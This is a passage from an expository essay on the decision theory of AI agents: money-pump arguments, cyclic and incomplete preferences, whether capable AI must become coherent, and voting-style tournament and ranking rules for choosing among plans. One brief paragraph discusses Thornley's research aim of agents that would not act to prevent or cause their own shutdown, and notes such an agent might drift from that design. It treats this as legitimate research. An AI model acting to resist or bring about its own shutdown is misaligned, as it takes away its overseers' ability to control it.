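Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole sequence. He also doubts that exploitability alone makes cyclic preferences irrational. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies decision-tree separability as the assumption that rules out resolute choice. Under this assumption, what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Whether or not this assumption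 holds for people, the designer of an AI agent can drop it by storing the plan and having the agent follow it.

A resolute agent sticks to its plan, but it first has to choose one. With Rabinowicz's trader, the possible results are D for nothing, B for one cent, A for two cents and D for three cents. D for three cents is clearly worse than D for nothing, but the first three results still form a cycle, so the unbeaten rule returns nothing and some other rule has to choose the plan.

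*Rational choice* shows how such a rule could work. Suppose the agent would accept any of the four results except ending with D after paying three cents. It refuses the offer on Monday because, with only two offers left, it can no longer lose three cents. It may still accept both of those offers and end with A after paying two cents, even though it prefers D. The agent would have accepted that result at the start, so it meets the agent's own standard, but a user who has to pay the two cents may object.

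The essay turns this into a general definition. An agent is rational if no sequence of choices can lead it to a result it would have rejected from the full list. This condition allows cycles, and it allows contraction consistency and beta to fail, but it requires gamma. If the rule returns only A from {A, B, D}, someone can make the agent choose first between two smaller menus, {A, D} and {B, D}. The agent will take D from the first and B from the second, so it can't get A. If the rule accepts two or all three plans, the agent can always reach an acceptable one. A designer can therefore keep a comparator that cycles and still meet the condition, as long as the agent accepts more than one plan in the cycle.

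### When the value of an option depends on what was rejected

Some cycles are not mistakes. Edward illustrates what Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit called external cyclicity with a princess who must choose between two princes and takes whichever would win a boxing match between them. According to the records, the first of three princes always beats the second, the second always beats the third, and the third always beats the first. Her choices form a cycle because she judges each prince only against the other one on offer.

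The money pump fails when the rejected option changes the value of the chosen one. Suppose an agent picks one of two chess programs and its opponent gets the other. Program A usually beats B, B usually beats D, and D usually beats A. If the agent has D and the opponent has B, the agent will pay to swap. If someone then offers it A, with B going to the opponent, it has no reason to pay again, because it already has the stronger program in its current pairing. The agent is choosing between pairings, and its preferences over pairings are not cyclic.

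The four plans are different unless the rejected plan affects how well the chosen one works. If B is just a way to complete a task, it is worth the same whether the agent rejected A or D.

### One choice from the full menu

A money pump needs a series of trades, so it can't exploit an agent that chooses once from the full menu and then acts. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann, 2023) gives the example of Sophie, a student who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose a degree only once, so nobody can lead her through a series of losing trades. But she can't justify any choice to herself, because whichever subject she picks, she prefers another one.

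Sandmann therefore interprets her cycle as indecision. If she were indifferent, she could justify choosing any of the three subjects, because none would be worse than another, but with a cycle she can't justify any of them, at least while she insists on an option that nothing beats. She might find a fourth subject that she prefers to all three, realize that a philosophy degree includes courses on quantum theory, which were her main reason for choosing physics, or lower her standard and pick at random. If she rejects these ways out and her preferences are still cyclic after further thought, Sandmann calls her solidly undecided.

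This interpretation suits an agent that has to explain its choices. When its comparator cycles, the agent can't truthfully tell the user that its plan beat every alternative. It can report the cycle and ask the user what matters most, which might lead to a better description of the plans. Sandmann considers this interpretation compatible with the money-pump argument, since someone can be undecided about one choice and also exploitable over a series of choices.

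Even a single choice can go wrong if the agent compares candidates one after another and keeps only the latest winner. Suppose the menu contains D, B, A and a copy of D that costs one cent more, and the agent compares them in that order. B beats D, A beats B, and the expensive copy beats A. The agent chooses the copy even though the cheaper original was on the menu, so its own procedure has the same effect as a money pump.

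The pump also works again when an agent can change its plan after choosing. Suppose a coding agent reconsiders its design whenever a reviewer suggests an alternative, and has to rewrite some files each time it switches. If the suggestions arrive in the right order, the agent will rewrite files three times and end with its original design. Bales notes that ordinary events can lead an agent through such a sequence without anyone intending it. A deliberate exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the options.

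A simple safeguard is for the agent to remember every option it has given up and refuse any option that is worse than one of them. The coding agent may switch from D to B, but it then refuses A, because A loses to D, and so it stops after one switch. Like resolute choice, this safeguard overrules the comparator's choice of A over B. The agent also has to keep the record from one session to the next, or the cycle can start again.

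### Missing preferences

Agents with missing preferences can lose in a different way. The traveller in the earlier example prefers a holiday in Cork with a €50 voucher (A+) to the same holiday without the voucher (A), but can't compare either with a holiday in Ayr (B).

Suppose she holds A+ and a trader offers her B for it. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. If the trader then offers her A for B, she may accept again. She has then given up €50 for nothing, although neither trade went against her preferences.

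This pump is weaker than the one for cycles, because the traveller's preferences allow both trades but require neither. In a cycle, the agent prefers each new plan to the one it holds, so it would have to overrule its comparator to refuse a trade. If the traveller decided on each trade by tossing a coin, she would lose the voucher one time in four.

The policy of remembering rejected options protects her completely. Once she has given up A+, she will not accept A, because A is worse than A+. The policy never forces her to choose an option she considers worse than another available one, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead. If it did, it would have to rule out an option she preferred to everything the policy still allowed. The policy only rules out an option if it is worse than something she already turned down, so by transitivity everything still allowed would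 be worse than that earlier option too. But an agent that looks ahead would not have turned down the earlier option to reach this choice.

A more cautious traveller might trade only when she prefers what she is offered. This also keeps her from losing the voucher, but it can make her miss an improvement. Suppose she starts with A and can exchange it for B, and then B for A+. She would refuse the first exchange and never get the voucher. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can compare A+ with A and accept both.

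These policies make her choices depend on the past. If her first choice is between plain Cork and Ayr, she may take either, but after giving up the voucher she will take only Ayr. An observer who sees only the later choice would wrongly conclude that she prefers Ayr.

### Whether capable AI systems must become coherent

The AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired a broader argument from exploitation. As Bales sets it out, anyone can lead an agent into a certain loss unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average utility. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI capable, and a capable system would not let itself be exploited. On this argument, advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility.

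The first step works only if there is a money pump against every agent that violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same. Continuity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers a gamble between A and C over B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B over the gamble when the chance of C is high enough.

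*Money-Pump Arguments* defends each condition with arguments of this kind, but Bales finds that the one for continuity does not show that the agent is certain to lose. It concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. The agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, though paying may look foolish. Bales suggests that an AI that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome might behave this way.

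The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the argument for completeness because an agent with missing preferences can avoid a certain loss by following the memory policy. His objection also affects Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions, since they assume that preferences are complete. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but he doesn't defend this view in detail. Thornley seems to be right about the traveller, who can avoid every such loss and still have no ranking of Cork and Ayr.

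Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Perhaps few people exploit such cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. Consistent preferences would not protect an AI from fraud or from traders with better information, so developers might do better to work on those problems.

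An AI with cyclic preferences may have a reason to pass the cycle on to a successor it helps build. Suppose the four-plan agent removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to D. The successor will then pay to get A instead of D, although the original agent prefers D to A.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation will at most make AI systems more consistent, mainly in situations they are likely to meet. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that more capable language models have fewer cycles in their choices between tasks.

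Another argument for completeness does not depend on an exploiter. It treats an agent with missing preferences as a couple who accept a trade only if both agree. One ranks Cork with the voucher first, plain Cork second and Ayr last. The other ranks Ayr first, Cork with the voucher second and plain Cork last. They agree only that the voucher improves Cork. Half the time they hold plain Cork and can swap it for Ayr. The other half they hold Ayr and can swap it for Cork with the voucher. One of them objects to each swap, so they keep plain Cork half the time and Ayr the other half.

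Before they know which case they will face, both would gain by agreeing to accept either exchange. They would still go to Ayr half the time, and the other half they would go to Cork with the voucher. If one case is more common than the other, they can keep the chance of Ayr the same by accepting the more common exchange only some of the time. The agreement amounts to a complete ranking, with Cork and the voucher first, Ayr second and Cork without the voucher last. So an agent with missing preferences seems to have a reason to fill them in.

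But an agent can make the same gain by planning ahead. If it knows how likely each case is, it can plan to accept both exchanges without forming a general preference between Cork and Ayr. In a different situation, it could still refuse to pay anything to move from one to the other. An agent that doesn't look ahead would miss the gain without noticing, so it would have no reason of its own to change. Any pressure to complete its preferences would then come from its developers or from the training process.

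Critics of this reply point out that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. An agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble, but it may have no preference between that gamble and what it already holds. Suppose it holds plain Cork and can exchange it for Ayr, with an even chance of then being offered Cork with the voucher. If it keeps plain Cork, it may later find that it missed the voucher. The two sides disagree about whether this is a mistake, since the exchange might have left the agent with Ayr, which it does not prefer to plain Cork.

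Developers may want some preferences to be missing. Thornley hopes to use missing preferences to build agents that would not give up anything to prevent or cause their own shutdown. He acknowledges that such an agent may have no reason to keep those preferences missing. If it acquired a preference for Cork over Ayr, it would start choosing Cork, and this would not conflict with its present preferences.

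## Rules that return a set of winners

A designer who keeps a cyclic comparator needs a weaker standard than "unbeaten", because the unbeaten rule returns nothing from some menus. Several rules accept every candidate with some claim to be the best, and they always return at least one. They use only the winner of each pair, not how probable each verdict was. In the four-plan example, their only input would be that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2014) compares twelve such rules.

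### Four rules and their winners

The top cycle is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat every candidate outside it. To find it, we start with a candidate that has the most wins, then repeatedly add every candidate that beats a member of the group until there are none left to add. Starting from A, we add D, which beats A, and then B and C, which beat D. The top cycle is {A, B, C, D}, so the rule excludes no candidates. Equivalently, the top cycle contains every candidate that can reach all the others through a chain of wins. C qualifies because C beats D, D beats A and A beats B.

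The case for C is weak, though, because B beats C and also beats D, the only plan that C beats. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everything that candidate beats. The uncovered set contains the candidates that no other candidate covers. B covers C, and no other plan covers anything, so the uncovered set is {A, B, D}.

A candidate is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other candidate in at most two steps, where each step goes from a candidate to one it beats. If X can't reach Y within two steps, then Y beats X and everything X beats, so Y covers X. Conversely, if Y covers X, then X and everything X beats lose to Y, so X can't reach Y within two steps. In the example, C beats only D and D beats only A, so C needs three steps to reach B. The other three plans are uncovered, because A reaches D through B, B reaches A through D, and D reaches B and C through A.

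The Copeland rule returns the candidates with the most pairwise wins. A and B have two each, and C and D have one each, so it returns {A, B}. A Copeland winner is never covered, because a candidate that covered it would have all its wins and at least one more.

The Banks set contains every candidate that beats all the others in some group that has no cycle and can't be enlarged without creating one. The example has three such groups: {A, B, C}, with A on top; {B, C, D}, with B on top; and {A, D}, with D on top. The Banks set is therefore {A, B, D}. C is on top of {C, D}, but that group doesn't count because B beats both members and can be added without creating a cycle.

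An agent can find a Banks winner without listing the groups. It starts with any plan, considers each of the others once, and switches only to a plan that beats every plan it has held so far. Each plan it turned down lost to at least one plan it held, so no plan beats all the plans it held, and the last one it took is a Banks winner. The same safeguard kept the coding agent in the previous section from paying to return to its original design.

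According to Seedig, the Banks set and the uncovered set are always identical when there are six or fewer candidates. The designer of an agent that compares six or fewer drafts therefore does not need to choose between the two sets.

### What each rule guarantees

All four rules follow the comparator when there are only two candidates, so they all violate contraction consistency when its comparisons form a cycle. They differ in their other guarantees.

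| | Top cycle | Uncovered set | Copeland rule | Banks set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners in the example | A, B, C, D | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, D |
| Returns only the Condorcet winner if there is one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a winner that wins one more comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores clones | Yes, but can return every copy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Excludes a plan that is worse than another on every criterion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
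| Satisfies expansion consistency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Returns the same set after rejected candidates leave | Yes | No | No | No |

A Condorcet winner is the only member of the top cycle, covers every rival, has the most wins, and ranks first in every maximal transitive subset used to define the Banks set.

A winner that gains another pairwise win remains a winner under all of these rules. Turning one of its losses into a win leaves its routes to the other candidates intact, because those routes start with its wins. Its Copeland count rises by one, and no rival's count rises. In the Banks set, it still beats everyone else in its old group, and still no candidate beats the whole group.

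Counting wins is vulnerable to clones. Suppose someone proposes D′, a near copy of D that loses to D and otherwise has the same results. B now has three wins, over C, D and D′, while A still has two, so the Copeland rule drops A even though neither A nor B has changed. Adding D′ can't change whether A or B is in the uncovered set, because D′ provides no route between other candidates that D didn't already provide. D also covers D′, so of the two, only D stays in the set. The top cycle returns both. If the agent then draws a winner at random, someone can improve the odds of a plan like C by submitting it several times.

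The top cycle can also return a plan that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose the comparator picks whichever plan is better on most of these three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C | D |
| Safety | D | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | D | A |

The verdicts are the same as in the four-plan example. B is cheaper, safer and faster than C, yet C is in the top cycle. The uncovered set excludes C, as it does any plan that ranks below another on every criterion. Because B ranks above C on every criterion, B also ranks above any plan Z on each criterion that puts C above Z. So B beats everything that C beats, and B covers C. The Copeland and Banks winners are always uncovered, so those rules exclude C too.

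The top cycle and the uncovered set satisfy expansion consistency, because a candidate that can reach everyone on each of two menus can also reach everyone on their union. The Copeland rule violates it, because it returns D from {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}, each a cycle in which every plan has one win, but rejects D from the full menu. Fey's *Choosing from a Large Tournament* cites Hervé Moulin's 1986 proof that the uncovered set is the most selective rule that satisfies expansion consistency, selects Condorcet winners and treats all names alike. The Banks set is sometimes smaller, so it must violate expansion consistency.

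The last row of the table is the set version of contraction consistency from *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*. The Copeland rule violates it in the example, because it returns A and B from the full menu but only A once C and D are removed. The uncovered set can violate it too. Suppose a plan E is added that beats B and loses to every other plan. A covers E, so E stays out of the set, but C now reaches B in two steps, because C beats E and E beats B, and so C enters the set. Someone who wants C considered can therefore get it into the set by proposing a plan that the rule will reject. The same thing happens with the Banks set.

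Seedig lists few rules that prevent this. One is the minimal covering set, the smallest group such that if any outsider joined, some member would cover that outsider. That set is {A, B, D} with or without E.

### How much the rules narrow a large menu

These rules help only if they exclude something, and on large random menus most of them don't. Suppose coin flips decide every comparison among n candidates. Candidate A covers candidate B if A beats B, which has probability 1/2, and none of the other n − 2 candidates both loses to B and beats A. Each of them does both with probability 1/4, so the expected number of covering pairs is n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻². This is 4.5 for ten candidates, 1.1 for twenty and 0.14 for thirty. For fifty it is about 0.001, so the uncovered set excludes something from at most about one menu in 800.

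Fey proves that the probability that the Banks set also contains every candidate approaches one as the menu grows. By Moulin's theorem, the same is true of any rule with the three properties above. Fey conjectured a similar result for the minimal covering set, and Scott and Fey (2010) proved it in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*. They also note that the bipartisan set, which contains the candidates that an optimal lottery could pick, usually keeps about half the menu.

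The Copeland rule almost never returns every candidate on a large menu, because they would all need exactly the same number of wins. Fey warns against treating this as a reason to prefer the rule, because in a large random tournament the winner usually has only slightly more wins than candidates the rule rejects.

Coin flips are an unrealistic model of a useful comparator. In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2018) let the probabilities differ from pair to pair. They assume only that the results are independent and that every candidate has at least some minimum chance of beating every other. If that minimum stays fixed as the number of candidates, n, grows, the top cycle and the uncovered set still end up containing every candidate. This also holds if the minimum shrinks slowly enough. For the top cycle, it must shrink more slowly than 1/n. For the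 uncovered set, it is enough that the minimum stays above about 1.42 × √(ln n / n).

They also simulated menus with a true order of strength and the same chance of an upset in every pair. With upsets in 30% of comparisons, the uncovered set almost never excluded anyone from menus of 100 or more. At 1,000 candidates, the bound just given is about 12%. With upsets in about 5% of comparisons, the uncovered set almost always excluded at least one candidate, but it could still contain hundreds.

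In another of their simulations, the stronger candidate's chance of winning grew with the distance between the two in the ranking, reaching certainty when the strongest met the weakest. Even so, the rules stopped excluding anyone as the number of candidates grew. The range of quality was fixed, so adding candidates made most neighbours in the ranking nearly equal. An agent that samples more and more drafts from one language model seems closer to this case than to the model of Pokharel and colleagues, in which each new candidate extends the range.

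Tournaments based on people's votes give very different results. Seedig examined 354 tournaments from a public library of preference data, and all but nine had a Condorcet winner. In those nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even with 242 candidates. He also simulated 51 voters with transitive rankings under several models. With at least ten candidates, every rule except the top cycle excluded at least three quarters of them on average.

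Much of the difference probably arises because the random models generate each pair's result independently, while a transitive ranking links a voter's verdicts on different pairs. Language-model judges seem to fall in between. The judges that Gupta and Kumar tested produced far fewer cycles than coin flips would, but they compared summaries from eight different systems. Before relying on a rule, a designer can run it on a few real menus to see how much it narrows the choice.

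### The tournament equilibrium set

None of the four rules considers the strength of the opponents that beat a candidate. Thomas Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set, from 1990, counts only losses to serious challengers. A candidate's serious challengers are the winners when the same rule is applied to only the candidates that beat it. This definition is recursive but not circular, because each step applies the rule to fewer candidates. A group is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers of its members. The rule returns the members of every retentive group that has no smaller retentive group inside it.

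| Plan | Plans that beat it | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | D |
| B | A | A |
| C | A and B | A |
| D | B and C | B |

A and B both beat C, but A beats B, so B is not a serious challenger of C. A retentive group that contains A must also contain D, and therefore B. B requires only A, which is already in the group, so {A, B, D} is retentive. A retentive group that contains C must also contain A, and therefore B and D, so it is not minimal. The tournament equilibrium set is {A, B, D}.

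Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has just one minimal retentive group. Researchers showed that, if this were true, the rule would have several desirable properties, including never dropping a candidate for winning one more comparison. In 2013 Felix Brandt and colleagues proved, without constructing one, that a counterexample exists, and Brandt and Seedig then found one with 24 candidates. The conjecture holds for every tournament of up to 14 candidates, so its failure does not affect an agent choosing among that few.

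A longer menu creates a more practical problem, the time needed to compute the rule. The preprint *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that deciding whether a given candidate belongs to the set is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for problems this hard. The difficulty comes from the recursion, since one candidate's membership can depend on the answers for many smaller menus. The competing groups that refuted Schwartz's conjecture are not the cause, because the result holds even for tournaments in which every menu has a single minimal retentive group.

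An agent needs only one acceptable plan, and finding one can be much easier than testing a given plan. Dickey and Terzoglou give a procedure that finds a member in time proportional to the square of the number of candidates, provided some candidate loses to at most four others. Their hard tournaments all meet this condition. Nobody knows whether any fast procedure works for every tournament. Testing whether a given candidate is in the Banks set is also hard, but the one-pass procedure above always finds a member quickly.

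### Proving that a candidate is a winner

A user may want to know why an agent considers its plan acceptable. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) uses a short list of comparisons, called a minimal support, to explain why a candidate is among the winners. These comparisons guarantee the candidate's place whatever the results of the other comparisons, and the guarantee would no longer hold if any of them were removed.

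One minimal support for A's membership in the uncovered set is "A beats B, A beats C, B beats D". These three results give A a route of at most two steps to every other plan, so the user can ignore the other three comparisons. "A beats B, B beats C, B beats D" also works, but Contet and colleagues recommend the support with the shortest routes.

The smallest supports for the top cycle and the uncovered set always contain n − 1 comparisons. With fewer, some rival would have no recorded loss and might beat everyone, in which case the rule would return only that rival. A support of n − 1 is enough because one comparison per rival can connect it to the winner by a shortest route. The Copeland rule can need many more, up to (n − 1) × ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, because the support must also limit every rival's number of wins. For ten candidates, the smallest support for an uncovered candidate contains 9 of the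 45 comparisons, and the smallest for a Copeland winner may contain 36.

A support proves only that a candidate is one of the winners. B and D also have supports, so A's support does not explain why the agent chose A over them. A support also does not show that the rule selects good candidates. For example, "C beats D, D beats A, A beats B" proves that C is in the top cycle, even when C is worse than B on every criterion.

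The comparisons in a support must also be right. Alqithami (2026) points out in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* that membership can change abruptly when an estimated probability crosses one half. In the four-plan example, the comparator picks C over D with probability 0.55. If more runs lowered this estimate to 0.45, C would lose every comparison, so the top cycle would shrink to {A, B, D} and the set of Copeland winners would grow to the same three plans. If instead A's probability of beating B fell from 0.60 to 0.45, B would beat every other plan and all four rules would return only B.

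Missing comparisons cause the same difficulty. If A beats B and B beats C but nobody has compared A with C, the set of winners could be A alone or all three. Assigning the missing comparison a probability of one half does not settle which. Alqithami trained models to predict the uncovered set from incomplete and noisy comparisons. In a synthetic test with 24 candidates, the best model predicted the exact set only 1.16% of the time, although its predictions overlapped substantially with the correct sets. An agent that reports a support can avoid part of this problem by using only comparisons it has made and repeated.

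### Choosing one of several winners

The agent can carry out only one plan, so the designer has to add a step that picks one from the set. When the menu is just the cycle of A, B and D, that step can't rely on the verdicts alone. Each plan beats one of the others and loses to the other, so a rule that doesn't depend on the plans' names can't treat them differently. Seedig notes that every such rule must return all three.

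Asking a person brings in new information. The rule shortens the list she has to consider, and the supports show her why each plan is on it. The designer has to specify whom the agent asks, what it shows her and what it does if she doesn't reply. Her answer is more useful if it includes a reason. Picking A without comment settles only that choice, but if she says that cost matters most, the designer can change the comparator to compare cost first, and it will then rank the plans A, B, C, D without a cycle. If the rule excludes almost nothing from a large menu, though, she is left with nearly the whole problem.

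Breaking ties by a fixed order doesn't require anyone to be available and always gives the same answer, but the designer has to rank every plan that might ever appear. Plans that an agent drafts as it goes have no natural order, and ranking them by order of arrival lets whoever draws up the list control every tie.

A fixed order can also destroy the guarantee that a winning plan still wins after it improves. Suppose the agent takes the first uncovered plan in the order C, D, A, B. In the example it takes D, because C is covered. If D improves and beats B as well, then C, which beats D, can reach B through D in two steps. C becomes uncovered, and the agent takes it instead of D. The Copeland rule with a fixed order avoids this, because an extra win puts a tied winner ahead of all the other plans.

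The designer can also apply a second rule to the winners of the first. In the example, counting wins on the full menu narrows the three uncovered plans to A and B, and A wins their direct comparison. This adds no outside ranking, but the designer has to specify which wins count. If only wins over other uncovered plans count, A, B and D have one each and the tie remains. If all wins count, D is eliminated because A and B beat C and D does not, even though the first rule has already ruled out C.

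Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, propose a second rule: count how many comparisons would have to be reversed to remove each winner, and prefer the winner with the highest count. This does not break the tie in the example, because one reversal is enough to remove any of them. Reversing A's win over B removes both A and D from the uncovered set, and reversing D's win over A removes B. Both reversals count as one change, although the comparator picks A over B in only 60% of runs and D over A in 70%. To use that difference, the designer needs a rule that takes the probabilities into account.

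## Rules that turn comparisons into scores or a ranking

A comparator's probabilities show how clearly one plan beats another, so a rule that uses them can often separate plans with equal numbers of wins. Some rules give each plan a score, while others choose the ranking that conflicts least with the comparisons. For the four plans, the rules produce different winners and different rankings.

### Borda scores

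A candidate's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the other candidates on the menu. Adding the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same order. B's total is 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.10, A's is 1.55, D's is 1.35 and C's is 1.00, so the ranking is B, A, D, C. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in eighteenth-century France.

The Borda rule can reject a Condorcet winner. On the menu {A, B, C}, A beats both others, but its total is 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25, while B's is 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30. B wins because it beats C by a wide margin, 0.90 to 0.10. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses that language-model training inherits from the rule.

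How bad this is depends on what the probabilities mean. If they are shares of annotators, the rule favours answers that most people choose over most alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe such answers as compromises and report the classic criticism that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. If the probabilities describe how reliably one judge reaches a verdict, B's 0.90 against C may only show that C is obviously poor, which is a weak reason to choose B over A when the judge usually prefers A.

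### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate X a score s(X) and derives the probability that X beats Y from the difference between their scores:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(X) − s(Y)))).

If two candidates have equal scores, each is chosen with probability 0.50. The higher-scored candidate is chosen with probability 0.73 if the gap is 1 and 0.88 if the gap is 2. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so researchers usually set the average score to zero. On menus of two candidates, this is the Luce rule from the section on revealed preference, with e^s(X) as the Luce score.

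To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable. For the four plans, with equally many comparisons of each pair, these are about 0.64 for B, 0.05 for A, −0.16 for D and −0.54 for C. The fitted model's probabilities differ considerably from the comparator's:

| Comparison | Comparator | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A over C | 0.65 | 0.64 |
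| D over A | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| B over D | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| C over D | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The model reverses three of the six verdicts but still reproduces each plan's Borda total. For A, the fitted probabilities of beating B, C and D are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.55, which add to 1.55.

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, is an online version of this fitting that adjusts the scores after each result instead of waiting for all of them. In its usual form, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a fixed step size and p is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the ratings before the game. If K is 32 and the players start level, the winner gains 16 points. An upset moves the ratings more than an expected win does. Because each update uses the current ratings, the final ratings depend on the order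 of the games, unlike scores fitted to all the results at once.

### Why Bradley–Terry fitting gives the Borda order

The match between the totals follows from the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the data. Suppose the comparator compares every pair equally often, and the developer can give each candidate any score. For a pair X and Y, let p be the observed probability that X wins and q the model's probability. The pair contributes p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q) to the log-likelihood, and the derivative of this contribution with respect to s(X) is p − q.

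At the best fit, these derivatives add up to zero for each candidate. So X's observed total, T(X), equals the total that the model predicts. Now let f(t) be the sum of the probabilities that a candidate with score t would beat each candidate on the menu, counting X's contest with itself as 1/2. Then

f(s(X)) = T(X) + 1/2 for every candidate X.

The function f is the same for all candidates and always rises with t, so one candidate has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

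According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo found the equation that sets observed totals equal to predicted totals in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Later researchers applied the result to reward models.

Developers often add a penalty for large scores, because the score of a candidate that won every comparison would otherwise grow without limit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this penalty adds a multiple of s(X) to the left side of the equation. The left side still rises with s(X), so the order remains the Borda order.

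The result also implies that if developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, the fitted scores follow the Copeland order, because every probability becomes 1 or 0 and a candidate's total becomes its number of wins. Discarding the probabilities as noise therefore changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. On {A, B, C}, this changes the winner from B, which has the highest Borda total, to A, which has the most wins.

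The equivalence fails when some pairs appear in the data more often than others. Suppose a developer saves effort by comparing every plan only with a fixed baseline. The Bradley–Terry model can then match every observed probability exactly, but the ranking depends on the baseline:

- With A as the baseline, it is D, A, B, C.
- With B, it is A, B, D, C.
- With C, it is B, A, C, D.
- With D, it is B, C, D, A.

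*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point more generally. Fitting still converges when the comparisons contain cycles, but the result depends on which pairs people compared and how often. In its example, this dependence reverses the ranking that people would reach by careful thought.

### How a cycle disappears

Suppose A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, each with probability 0.70. Every plan has a Borda total of 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, so all three have the same Bradley–Terry score. The fitted model predicts 0.50 for each pair, as it would if the judge tossed a coin, so the scores don't show whether the judge has clear preferences or none.

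Elo ratings don't show the cycle either. Suppose three plans start at 1,500 with K set to 32. If the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, all three end within two points of 1,500. Anyone who sees only the ratings will conclude that the plans are about equally good.

A designer who keeps the comparisons can detect the problem by checking them against the fitted probabilities, as in the table above. An error of 0.20 on each pair of the symmetric cycle would be easy to see given enough runs. But many developers keep only the scores, and the error can't be detected from those alone.

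### Searching for the closest ranking

Other rules produce a ranking directly. Any ranking of the four plans has to reverse at least one verdict, since the verdicts contain cycles. The Slater rule picks a ranking that reverses as few as possible. Reversing the verdict for D over A is enough here, because all three cycles include it. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D. No other single reversal breaks every cycle.

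The Slater rule ignores how clear the reversed verdict was. D's margin over A is 0.40, the third largest of the six. The Kemeny rule instead minimizes the sum of the reversed margins. The main ways to break all the cycles are:

| Reversed verdicts | Total margin | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| D over A | 0.40 | A, B, C, D |
| A over B, C over D | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | B, D, A, C |
| A over B, A over C | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | B, C, D, A |
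| B over D, C over D | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | D, A, B, C |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore B, D, A, C. It reverses two verdicts, one more than the Slater ranking, but both are close calls.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, reaches the same ranking without a search. It goes through the verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked:

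1. B over C (0.80) and B over D (0.60) are compatible, so the rule locks both.
2. D over A (0.40) puts A below D, and so below B.
3. A over C (0.30) puts C last.
4. A over B (0.20) would complete a cycle with B over D and D over A, so the rule skips it.
5. C over D (0.10) would complete a cycle with D over A and A over C, so the rule skips it too.

Ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule can produce different rankings. Ranked pairs never reverses a result with a large margin to keep several with smaller margins, but the Kemeny rule does so whenever the smaller margins add up to more.

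Ranked pairs also takes much less computation than finding a Slater or Kemeny ranking. It sorts n(n − 1)/2 verdicts and checks whether each would create a cycle, which a computer can do quickly even for hundreds of candidates. Finding a Slater or Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large menu. Trying every ranking means checking 24 for four candidates and 3.6 million for ten. A better method finds the best ranking of every subset, starting with the smallest, and reuses the results for larger subsets. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives the number of steps as proportional to n × 2ⁿ, which is about 10,000 for ten candidates, 21 million for twenty and 44 trillion for forty. An agent can therefore compute an exact Kemeny ranking of twenty drafts, but for forty it usually needs an approximation or some special structure in the verdicts.

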